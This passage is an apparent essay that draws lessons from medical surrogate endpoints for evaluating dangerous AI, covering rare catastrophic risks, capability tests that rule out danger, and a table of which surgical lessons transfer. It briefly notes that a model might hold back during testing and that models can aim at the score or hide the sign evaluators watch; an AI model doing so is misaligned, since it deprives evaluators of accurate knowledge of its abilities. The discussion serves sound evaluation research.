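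The case for outcome measures holds only if it is acceptable to wait for the outcome, and some AI harms would be too severe for that. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators need to know before anyone builds one.

Waiting also works badly for rare events. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens no more than once in a million uses, evaluators would need to see about three million uses without one. By then they would have taken the risk three million times, possibly with a model that the developer was about to replace.

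*The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, which examines two fast routes to drug approval in Europe, describes Fleming and Powers's four-level scale. True clinical outcomes are at the top, followed by validated surrogates, then unvalidated surrogates that are "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and finally mere correlates. Most AI benchmarks probably belong in the bottom two levels. In medicine, a third-level surrogate can still justify action when the intervention is safe and there is evidence that the risk of side effects is acceptable.

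With dangerous AI, acting early would mean delaying or restricting a system instead of approving it, so weaker evidence can be enough. If a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the delay is justified when it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster. Nobody can estimate such numbers precisely. A developer who stopped for every weak correlate of harm would never release anything, but requiring proof of harm before acting would be a worse rule.

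The best tests for ruling out a danger measure an ability that the harm requires. A model that can't find security holes can't find them for an attacker, so a low score would rule out that danger, just as the death of a replanted finger rules out function. A high score wouldn't prove that anyone will come to harm, but a test meant to rule out danger doesn't need to prove that. A low score is reassuring only if the test measured the model's full ability, and the model might have held back or the testers might have set it up poorly.

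In CAST, the heart drugs removed the warning sign but left patients in more danger. Developers risk a similar mistake if they respond to a bad test result by training the model until it stops misbehaving in that test. The training may have removed the cause of the misbehaviour, or only the sign that evaluators were watching. Keeping some tests out of training would help to tell these apart, as would measuring harm in several ways, since a change that hides one sign may not hide the rest.

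### What transfers

| Lesson from surgery | Does it transfer to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether people can use the result | Yes | A high score can coexist with little benefit |
| Compare with what would have happened otherwise | Yes | The comparison is just as necessary, though the comparator is harder to find |
| Count the cases that people turned away or held back | Yes | Selection distorts success rates in the same way |
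| Use a quick measure to check one step | Yes, if nobody has trained for it | It shows where a failure occurred |
| Count the burden on the user | In part | The work recurs with each task and can fall on people who didn't choose the system |
| Multiply the pass rate by the useful share | In part | It works only where failing the test rules out usefulness |
| Follow people for years | In part | Findings about people last longer than findings about a model |
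| Use one questionnaire for function | No | AI systems have too many purposes |
| Assume that measuring leaves the thing measured unchanged | No | Developers and models can aim at the score |
| Wait for outcomes before judging | Not for catastrophic harm | The outcome is what people need to prevent |
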